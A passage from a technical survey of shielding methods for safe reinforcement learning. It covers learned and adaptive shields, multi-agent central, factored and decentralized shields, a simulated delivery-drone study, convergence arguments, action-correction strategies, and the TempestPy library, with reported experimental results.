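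With more data, the ranges narrowed and the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true model. Errors in the model still add up over time, but here they reduce the agent's reward rather than its safety. The bound on the lost reward contains the term Tη, where η is the largest error in the transition probabilities and T is a number of steps.

Each safety figure comes from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 were safe, the probability of a violation could still be 6% per episode. The tests can therefore reveal a bad shield, but assurance that a shield is safe has to come from the proof.

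The shield protects the agent from its first training episode, but learning the shield beforehand requires sampling every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, up to 20,000 times. The researchers did this in a simulator, which needs to cover only the safety-relevant part of the environment. On a physical robot, collecting this data would itself require a shield.

### Collecting the data during training

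*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates the MDP from the training episodes as the agent learns, and updates the shield from time to time. Early estimates are so uncertain that every action seems unsafe. The shield then allows only the actions that look least risky, so the agent can keep moving and gathering data, but there is no guarantee that these actions are safe.

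The most important change came with the first update, after 1,000 of 10,000 episodes in the environment where the researchers tracked exploration. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield had access to the true model. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, despite a large penalty for violations. Some updates temporarily reduced performance because the agent had to adjust to new restrictions.

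### Learning about many states from one observation

The methods based on counting learn about each state separately, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* assumes instead that the transition probabilities have the form

P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u) ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u) ν_d(A),

where x is the state, u the action and A any set of next states. The designer knows the d features φ but not the quantities ν. An observation in one state then carries information about every other state with similar features, and the program can estimate the probability of staying safe by linear regression.

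The aim is to find a probabilistic controlled invariant set, which is a set of states from which some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The search resembles the computation of the water tank's winning region:

1. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the safety rule.
2. For each state, it estimates the highest probability of staying in the set for N steps and subtracts a safety margin, which is larger where the data say less.
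3. It removes the states where the result is below 1 − ε.
4. It repeats the last two steps until nothing more is removed.

The final set depends on the data and may look safe only by luck, so the program tests it on new data not used in the search. If the set passes, it has the required property at a confidence level the designer chooses. Each later update also needs new data, because if the program kept testing sets on the same data, one without the property would eventually pass.

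The guarantee covers N steps, and the paper's algorithms are written for N = 1. Small risks can therefore add up over many steps, as they did for PAC-MAN. With ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of staying in the set for 4,000 steps is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

For the first episodes, the method assumes that the designer can supply a small initial set of states, along with actions that keep the system inside it. The agent starts in this set, which grows as data come in.

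The researchers tested it on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car had to keep its position and speed within fixed limits. They used 108 features, a grid of 6,000 points and 30 random seeds.

| Agent | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
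| Deep Q-learning, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The lower success rate with SARSA may be due to the task, since the car needs momentum to leave the valley and the shield restricts it near the limits. The proof doesn't strictly cover these runs, because the researchers set the safety margin with a tuning parameter rather than from the theoretical confidence level. They describe the linear form as a compromise and don't claim that it represents the physics of a real system.

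### Adaptive shields without such bounds

Some shields learn to recognize dangerous actions without a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) train a contrastive autoencoder, a network that compresses each state-action pair into a few features and pushes safe and unsafe pairs apart. Their post-shield replaces actions whose features resemble those of unsafe pairs.

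This method works in continuous environments without prior knowledge. Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations during training than other safe exploration methods, while earning competitive rewards. But the network needs examples of unsafe actions before it can recognize them, so it offers little protection at the start. There is also no proven limit on how often it will mistake a dangerous action for a safe one.

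*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) does part of the learning before the agent's training begins. A network learns from a recorded data set how the dynamics can vary, then infers during operation which variant applies. The shield uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in the network's forecasts. The theory relates these errors to the average rate of safety costs, under assumptions about how the costs are structured. The shield consistently reduced violations in simulated tests under conditions outside the training range, but the method requires recorded data.

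## Several robots in one space: central, factored and decentralized shields

The shields described so far protect a single agent and treat anything else that moves as part of the environment, either adversarial or random. When several robots learn in the same space, the designer can shield all of them, so each can rely on the others to avoid certain actions. But whether one robot's move is safe may depend on what another does at the same moment.

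Suppose two robots arrive together at a doorway that fits only one of them. Each can go or wait.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | collision | safe |
| Robot 1 waits | safe | safe |

If each robot picks independently from its own list of allowed actions, any action on the first list can occur with any action on the second, so the possible combinations form a product set. The three safe combinations don't form a product set, because allowing all three would require "go" on both lists, and then both robots might go. The largest product sets without a collision are {go, wait} × {wait} and {wait} × {go, wait}. So one robot has to give up "go", or the two have to communicate.

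Working out each list separately is even more restrictive. If a list may contain only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither list includes "go" and the robots wait forever. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the same pattern of three safe pairs to show how such lists can exclude a team's best behavior.

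### One shield for all the robots

The simplest solution is a central shield, which checks the choices of all the robots together. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute it by solving a safety game, as for the water tank. The robots form one player, and each joint action consists of one move for each robot. If a joint action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few robots' moves as possible, and it penalizes only the robots whose moves it changed. At the doorway, it would stop one robot and let the other go.

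A central shield allows all three safe combinations, but it has to receive every robot's choice before any of them moves. The computation needed to build it also grows quickly with the number of robots. On a map with 100 cells and five possible moves, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and 25 joint actions. Four robots have 100 million positions and 625 joint actions, and ten have 10²⁰ positions and almost ten million joint actions. A coarser model, such as one that records only the distances between robots, makes these numbers smaller, but they still grow exponentially. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots in their grid worlds.

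### Dividing the space

Their second method, factored shielding, gives each shield a region of the map instead of a fixed group of robots. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It finds the shield responsible for each robot. If a robot's move would cross a border, the program turns the move into a request to leave one shield and join another.
2. Each shield checks the moves and requests in its region and replaces unsafe ones.
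3. A robot crosses the border only if both shields agree. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of a corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6. A robot in cell 4 tries to move to cell 3, where another robot is standing. The first shield blocks the move, so the robot stays in cell 4. This would be dangerous if the second shield had already let a third robot into cell 4. Because a neighboring shield may block a robot from leaving, each shield must keep other robots out of that robot's cell until it has left.

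The size of each game depends on how many robots can be in the region at once, not on the total number. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that this saves little if many agents interact closely.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both methods with two robots on four maps. In the factored version, each shield covered a 3 × 3 block. The robots learned with CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which each robot considers the other only where conflicts occur. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes.

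| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, but on every map robots earned less with factored shields than with the central one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that robots lose time switching shields. They describe the learned policies as similar in quality, but on the MIT map the reward with factored shields was about half that with the central shield.

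Independent Q-learners still collided when trained with larger collision penalties, and on two of the maps they stopped reaching their targets to avoid the penalty.

Factored shields also worked for four robots, which were too many for a central shield. In 20,000 training episodes, unshielded robots collided about 207 times in one navigation task and 14,419 times in another. The shielded robots never collided, but they earned less reward than the unshielded robots in the second task. Computing the shields took less than two minutes in every example.

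### Splitting a central shield

Factored shields still have to exchange requests and answers before every move. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a finished central shield into individual shields that need no communication at run time. For each situation the central shield distinguishes, their algorithm builds one list of actions per robot:

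1. It picks any safe joint action and puts each robot's part of it on that robot's list.
2. It goes through the robots in turn and considers adding each of their other actions.
3. It adds an action only if every new combination is safe and every robot can still work out the shield's next state.

At the doorway, the algorithm might start with only "wait" on each robot's list. It can add "go" for robot 1, because robot 2 can only wait. It then has to reject "go" for robot 2, because both robots might then go at once. Robot 1 has the right of way only because the algorithm considered it first. Once robot 1 is through the doorway, robot 2's list can include "go".

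The last condition in step 3 is necessary because a shield with memory has a state that each agent must track without knowing what the others did. Suppose several agents each control a valve and observe only the flow of water through every valve. An open valve sometimes lets no water through, so when an agent sees no flow through another agent's valve, it cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed. If the shield's next state depends on which it is, the agents can lose track of the shield's state.

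Every robot must therefore be able to work out the same safety-relevant information from its own observations. For collision avoidance, this can be the robots' relative positions, so a robot that cannot see the others cannot use these shields.

In the grid worlds, two robots have 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of these on average, and the individual shields allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. But the average includes many situations in which the robots are far apart and splitting the shield rules out no additional actions. The extra restrictions apply when the robots are close together and freedom to coordinate matters most. The central shield took about five minutes to compute, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

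Melcer and colleagues trained independent Q-learners with each kind of shield on the same four maps, with fixed and random starting positions. No shielded robot collided, and returns were similar in most cases. With random starting positions, however, robots with individual shields earned lower returns on two maps, 80.3 compared with 88.4 on Pentagon and 73.1 compared with 78.1 on SUNY.

They also tested robots with momentum that could observe only their relative positions. With random starts, the returns were 80.5 with individual shields and 70.8 with a central one. Unshielded robots had a return of 33.2 and broke the safety rule about 116 times in 100 test episodes. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives a possible reason why the greater freedom under a central shield may not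 help. A central shield may allow a robot's move at one time and block it at another because of something the robot cannot observe, such as another robot's choice. To an independent learner, this looks like an environment that keeps changing.

The method starts from a central shield, so it does not avoid the exponential growth. It also inherits any mistakes in the model. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

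### Robots that see different things

The 2024 paper drops the requirement that all robots observe the same information. Suppose two robots each choose left or right. They must choose the same side in one situation and opposite sides in another, but only robot 1 can tell which situation they are in. If robot 1 always goes left, robot 2 has no action that is safe in both situations. If robot 2 always goes left instead, robot 1 can choose the side that keeps both safe.

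Melcer and colleagues encode the choices for all situations in one formula and give it to a SAT solver, because an algorithm that handles one situation at a time may pick the wrong solution. No algorithm can solve the general problem of finding individual shields for robots with different observations. Their method always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists.

In one test, two robots had to move at every step and could see only neighboring cells. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other robot up to five cells away for one step and then had to recharge. On a 6 × 6 grid with a recharge time of five, robots with memoryless shields had a return of −20.6. Shields that remembered one earlier step raised it to 56.0, because a sighting of the other robot shows which moves are safe for a short time afterwards. Unshielded robots had a return of 83.5 but about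 five safety violations per 100 episodes.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot's shield a longer memory. The shield tracks all the states the whole system might be in, much like the belief supports of Carr and colleagues. The designer can also prescribe a sequence of safe states. Even two blind robots could then share the doorway, since their shields would only have to count steps to let robot 1 go at the first step and robot 2 at the second.

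Yang and Yoshida tested robots that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Two unshielded robots collided in 72.7% of runs. With the less restrictive of two shields, no robots collided, but the shield sometimes could not find an action that was certain to be safe.

| Robots | Distance each robot can see | Runs in which all reached their targets | Runs in which the shield had no safe action |
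|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | none | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The more restrictive shield never ran out of safe actions, but it often kept the robots where they were. Two robots reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

### Relying on each other's guarantees

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling replace the central shield with one shield per agent, each computed from a small game that contains only the variables that agent observes. Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and a learning agent controls each of the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

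For a car in the middle, no such shield exists at first, because the car behind might crash into it, and after a crash both cars stop and can no longer control the gap ahead. Each car is therefore allowed to assume that the car behind will not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees.

Such arguments can easily become circular. Suppose each robot at the doorway must guarantee that there will be no collision, and may assume that the other guarantees the same. Under this assumption, going through the doorway is harmless, so both shields allow it and the robots collide. Each shield meets its guarantee if the other does, but nothing ensures that either will.

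Brorholt and colleagues rule this out by numbering the agents and letting each rely only on the guarantees of lower-numbered agents. The rearmost car is number 1, so its shield must work whatever the other cars do. Car 2 may rely on car 1's guarantee, car 3 on those of cars 1 and 2, and so on. Each car's guarantee holds if those of all lower-numbered cars hold, so by induction they all hold.

The proof must also account for the program computing car 2's shield without exact information about what car 1's shield will allow. In place of car 1's actual shield, the program uses the most permissive shield that keeps car 1's guarantee. Car 1's actual shield cannot allow more than this, so car 2's shield remains safe.

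At the doorway, robot 1 could guarantee that it waits whenever robot 2 is at the door. Robot 2 could then rely on this guarantee and go through. The numbering determines the right of way, as the order of the robots did when Melcer and colleagues split a central shield.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them with agents, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200-metre range, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it. However, the designer has to supply the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art".

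### Guarantees in both directions

Some tasks have no natural order, because each agent needs a promise from the other. For these, Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together. They write each agent's promise as an LTL safety formula, translate the formulas into automata and combine these with a model of the whole environment. They then search for a winning region, a set of states where each agent has a list of actions and any combination of listed actions keeps all the promises and keeps the system in the region.

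This avoids the circular argument because the proof goes forward in time. All the promises hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, every allowed combination of actions keeps them true at the next. The two "no collision" promises at the doorway would fail this check if both lists contained "go". The check also requires that the promises together imply the whole team's safety rule.

In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. It can never safely enter a doorway if the other two might step off their plates at any time, but it can if both guarantee that they will stay until it reaches the goal.

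Several sets of promises may be safe, so a program chooses among them during training based on how much reward the team earns. It switches only between episodes because the agents may be relying on the current promises during an episode. In the largest tasks, the search covered up to 12,001 sets of promises and found up to 390 safe ones.

Shields that treated the agents separately did not exist for the chosen safety rules in three of the six tasks. In the other three, shields based on promises earned more reward than the separate shields and came close to the results of a central shield. But computing shields based on promises again requires a game over the joint states of all agents, so the method loses the main computational advantage of Brorholt and colleagues' separate games.

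### Training one agent after another

Brorholt and colleagues also train their agents one after another, which they call cascading learning. In the line of cars, what an agent observes depends on the car ahead but not on the car behind, because the shields prevent crashes from behind. Training therefore starts with the agent closest to the front and moves backwards, while the safety proof starts at the rear. Each agent learns behind cars whose policies are already final, so it doesn't have to adapt to changes in their behavior.

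The cost of a run is the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds. Shielded cars that acted at random averaged 71,871. A single shielded policy for all nine cars was hardly any better, probably because it had too many joint states and actions to learn from. Cascading learning reduced the average cost to 26,435 with the same total number of training episodes.

The unshielded agents used for comparison were trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and a large penalty for unsafe states. They often had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties. The best MAPPO policy had a cost of 16,854, well below that of cascading learning, but its cars followed one another so closely that they risked crashing.

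The second task was a chemical plant with ten production units that supply one another and two consumers. A shield can guarantee that a unit near the consumers won't run empty only if the units that feed it don't run empty. The shields took less than a second to compute. Cascading learning had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy and 291 for MAPPO.

Cascading learning requires that the agents' dependencies do not form a loop. Each agent also minimizes only its own cost, so the result may not be best for the group. For example, a car might brake in a way that keeps its own gap small but makes it harder for the cars behind to follow closely.

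### Shields that merge and split

Factored shields can delay robots at artificial borders between regions of the map. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) instead uses shields that move with the robots. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When robots come close to each other, the program computes one shield for the whole group, and when they move apart, it splits this shield again. If all the robots gather in one place, their shared shield works like a central shield but covers only the next k steps.

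In grid worlds with four robots, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but robots with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their goals. Xiao and colleagues also tested up to 12 agents with momentum, using known equations of motion. In a task where 12 agents had to spread out over different targets, those trained with a safety penalty collided 38.2 times on average, while the shielded agents never collided. Agents protected by control barrier functions did not collide either but earned slightly less reward.

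Xiao and colleagues state that their shields keep the agents safe at every step. They prove that each shield prevents violations during the k steps it covers and that a new shield then takes over, but they don't prove that a safe action will be available at that point. Brorholt and colleagues therefore note that these shields do not guarantee lasting safety. The Atari shield that searched five steps ahead had the same weakness.

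The guarantee is weaker still when the agents learn the model. In another experiment, a neural network learned to predict each agent's next position from its position, velocity and action, and the program computed the shields from these predictions. With eight agents, the safety rate stayed above 90%. The paper's formula counts steps with a collision, but the results make sense only if the rate is the share of steps without one, so up to a tenth of steps could have involved a collision. Xiao and colleagues refer to safety "with high probability", but their analysis does not account for errors in the learned model, so no proof gives a value for that probability.

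*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) describes shields that need neither a model nor a written safety rule. A neural network scores each robot's possible actions between 0 and 1, and the robot may take any action that scores above 0.5. Another part of the network predicts whether a joint action is safe. By design, this prediction is never lower than the lowest individual score. Once the network has learned that it is unsafe for both robots to go through the doorway, at least one robot's score for "go" must therefore be low. The network also scales the scores so that every robot has at least one allowed action.

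This method greatly reduced violations in experiments, but the network learns from violations, so the robots must first experience some. The individual shields are certain to be safe only if the network's predictions are correct. The method also assumes that every state has a safe joint action, which is not true for robots that may need several steps to stop because of their momentum.

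## A delivery drone: what shielding does to exploration and the learned policy

A shield changes what an agent experiences during training, so it can change how quickly the agent learns and which policy it ends up with. In a 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate both effects with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a grid.

### Two experiments with drones

In both experiments, the agent earned a reward for reaching its target and lost reward for each collision and each step. It used a version of PPO that accepts action masks, and a pre-shield supplied the mask.

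In one experiment, a second drone flies in the same area. The shield's model assumes that this drone is always trying to cause a collision, so the safety guarantee holds however it flies. Across five runs of about 120,000 steps, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule and, on average, converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield handles the hard part of this task, which is avoiding the other drone.

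In the other experiment, a single drone flies among buildings in a wind that blows it off course with a probability of 5%. Three shields limited the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carries a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way around a building.

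Stricter limits led to fewer crashes. But the agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a limit of 0.

A pre-shield only removes actions, so any policy that is possible with the shield is also possible without it, and the best unshielded policy must earn at least as much as the best shielded one. A shielded agent could still earn more here because the unshielded agent had not found that policy after 400,000 steps. Part of the gap may also come from measuring reward during training, when PPO still picks some actions at random and a shield keeps many of these from ending in a crash. With a limit of 0, reward is low because the shield blocks the shorter routes, and more training would not open them.

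### Why a shielded agent can still converge

A shield and an MDP together form another MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q the state of the shield. With a pre-shield, the actions available in (s, q) are the ones on the shield's list. With a post-shield, the agent can propose any action a, and the shield carries out action b with probability σ(b | s, q, a). The new transition probabilities are

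P′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = Σ σ(b | s, q, a) · P(s′ | s, b),

where the sum runs over the actions b that take the shield from q to q′. If a is safe, the shield always carries out a itself. The rewards combine in the same way.

Any learning algorithm that converges on all finite MDPs therefore converges on this one. Tabular Q-learning, for example, finds an optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its updates at a suitable rate.

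The argument has two conditions. The agent must be able to observe q. Otherwise, the same action can have different results in states that look identical to the agent, as with the water tank's valve. The drone's shield needs no memory because a collision depends only on current positions, so an agent that observes those positions needs no extra input.

The shield must also respond the same way throughout training. It may replace an unsafe action at random, but the distribution σ must stay fixed. Pranger and Könighofer describe a fallback that breaks this condition by choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value. The estimates change as the agent learns, so the shield can replace the same unsafe action with different safe ones early and late in training.

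The convergence argument does not establish how quickly an algorithm converges, and it applies only to algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee. PPO and deep Q-learning have no general guarantee when they use neural networks, with or without a shield. Even an algorithm that converges finds a policy that is optimal only for the shielded problem. For the drone with a risk limit of 0, that policy takes the long way around.

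### Shields that change during training

Several of the shields in earlier sections change while the agent learns. Jansen and colleagues lower δ when PAC-MAN stops making progress, Heck and colleagues' online shield permits more choices after each episode, and Waga and colleagues rebuild their shield as data come in. Könighofer and colleagues describe risk limits that tighten when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relax as it becomes more competent. In each case, the agent may have to learn a problem that keeps changing.

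If the shield eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on, because tabular Q-learning converges from any initial estimates. A designer can also make the changing quantity part of the shield's state. If δ follows a fixed rule and the agent can observe both δ and whatever the rule depends on, the combined system is an MDP again. For example, the risk allowance from the section on the five-state decision problem changes at every step, but it is part of the state.

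### When a shield leaves the best safe return unchanged

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) gives conditions under which the best return with a shield equals the best return of any safe policy. Its "safety filter" replaces unsafe actions, as a post-shield does, but works directly on the original, often continuous states instead of a finite abstraction.

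Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. A filter φ turns a proposed action a in state s into the action φ(s, a). It is perfect if it always keeps the system in Ω and never changes an action that would already keep it there. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the filter and the environment do not change over time.

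The proof shows that the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Whatever the agent proposes, its filtered behavior is safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same return with the filter as without it. Similarly, a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe return, provided the filter stays on.

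A shield computed from an overcautious model, like the water tank's, is not perfect because it blocks some safe actions. The theorem also requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so it does not conflict with Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns specifications that tolerate some risk.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe learning tasks. They could not feasibly compute an exact filter with more than 40 continuous observations, so they trained one neural network to estimate which states are safe and another as a fallback policy. One filter used the safety estimate. The other, much like Bastani's model predictive shielding, simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely.

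Over five training runs per task, the filter that simulated a stop allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the estimate allowed some, but fewer than an ordinary agent or one trained with CPO committed. Agents trained with either filter finished with returns at least as high as those of the other two agents. These results support the theorem only indirectly because neither filter is perfect. The simulation, for instance, may reject an action that a better fallback policy would have made safe.

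### What the agent explores

Shields can speed up learning because a crash often ends an episode before the agent has found any reward. Suppose an untrained drone has a 10% chance of crashing at every step and needs 30 steps to reach its target. It gets there in 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% of episodes, so it needs about 24 attempts on average to see its first reward. A shield that prevents crashes allows every episode to last 30 steps. Könighofer and colleagues therefore expect shields to help most when rewards are sparse.

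The benefit is smaller when the agent has little reason to go near danger. One of Oh and colleagues' tasks rewards the car for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. Driving faster earns more reward but makes hitting a wall more likely, and the filter that simulated a stop made learning substantially faster. In the other task, the car drives to a goal among pillars. The shortest path is often clear, and the filter made much less difference.

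How a shield corrects actions also affects what the agent tries. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking and replacement with projection, which takes the safe action closest to the one proposed. Suppose a rotor's thrust can be anything from −1 to 1, values above 0.4 are unsafe, and the agent picks an unsafe value 30% of the time. Projection then sets the thrust to 0.4, the edge of the safe range, in 30% of steps, far more often than any other value. Replacement with a random safe action spreads those steps evenly over the safe range. Masking fits the pattern of the agent's own choices into the safe range.

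The next table shows results for the quadrotor from the section on placing the shield, averaged over 30 test episodes. The percentages are the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Rewards closer to zero are better. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions.

| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
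| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| Projection | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25, 26% |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33, 44% | −0.24, 2% | −0.22, 26% |

All the shielded agents were safe. Replacement did best on average across the five algorithms in the study, but the ranking varied by algorithm, as the table shows. Masking was the best method with TD3 and the worst shielded method with continuous PPO. The standard deviations reach 0.16, so small differences mean little.

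Projection needed the most corrections in nearly every comparison here. Krasowski and colleagues observed that it often leaves the system near the limit of what is safe, where fewer safe actions are available at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can then leave the agent with almost no safe actions. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the researchers had to reuse earlier solutions or switch to a fallback controller. They recommend projection mainly to designers who already have a suitable controller.

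The shielded agents started training with higher rewards than the unshielded ones and converged at a similar speed or faster. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller set of actions, but add that unsafe actions can sometimes teach an agent useful things about its environment. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that an agent that never enters unsafe states has no data about them, which may make it harder for the agent to generalize, and that a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

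A shield can also hinder an agent at the start of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated drifting car learned faster and earned more reward with a filter. But early on, the filter had to change the agent's steering commands heavily, and the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended prematurely. As the agent improved, the filter intervened less and episodes became longer.

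### Policies that rely on the shield

As the water tank example showed, an agent trained behind a post-shield may not learn to stop proposing unsafe actions, because it can assign an unsafe action the same value as the safe one that replaces it.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* calls this confusion "action aliasing".

In the hardest setting of this 2026 paper, three agents had to avoid each other and four obstacles. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. Those trained with implicit Q-learning, which avoids relying on actions missing from its data, collided in 8.0%.

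The paper's remedy is to train the policy to imitate a filtered controller as well as to earn reward. Without the filter, none of these policies collided in the same setting. With 16 agents, which the training data did not include, 2% to 13% of their episodes still ended in a collision, compared with every episode for policies trained without imitation. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee of shielded training applies only to the corrected action, so a policy loses it when the shield is removed.

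A penalty for corrections makes an unsafe proposal look worse than the action that replaces it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract

α · ‖a − φ(s, a)‖²

from the reward, so a proposal costs more the further it is from the executed action. An optimal policy then never proposes an action that needs correcting. A real training run may stop short of that optimum, and they note that nothing guarantees the learned policy will always propose safe actions. In the quadrotor table above, a penalty reduced corrections from 23% to 10% of steps with continuous PPO and random replacement, but it made no real difference with TD3.

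Adding a filter only after training can also make the agent chatter, moving jerkily and inefficiently as it repeatedly attempts actions that the filter stops. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated this with a real Crazyflie quadrotor that had to follow a set path. A controller trained without the filter tracked the path poorly when the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. They also used the filter to start each episode in a state from which safe flight was possible.

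Newer work supports training with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter and a policy together, found that returns fell when the policy did not train through the filter. Safety also worsened slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

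### Shields in a standard training program

Trying out a shield used to require a lot of custom code. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library TempestPy connects Tempest, the program that computed the drone's shields, to Gymnasium, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments. The user supplies a model in the PRISM model checker's language, a safety property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a risk limit. Before training, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state, as for PAC-MAN. During training, it translates each observation into a state of the model and either masks or replaces the actions that exceed the limit.

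Their second tool, Minigrid Safe, automatically generates the model for a collection of grid worlds. It adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters to MiniGrid, a popular library of simple environments. The shield treats these characters as adversaries, even if they only follow a fixed patrol route.

Pranger and Könighofer tested both tools with PPO and averaged the results over five runs. On the slippery grid next to lava, shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high rewards early in training and only a few falls. Some falls are to be expected because the limits apply to each decision, and the risks can add up over a run, as they did for PAC-MAN.

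In another grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. With a shield set to a risk limit of 0, it quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. Without a shield, its reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching it throughout training. In the similar drone experiment, the unshielded agent eventually did as well as the shielded one.

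TempestPy lists every state of the model individually, so it works only for small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states at once. For environments other than Minigrid Safe's grid worlds, users still have to write both the model and the function that translates observations into its states.
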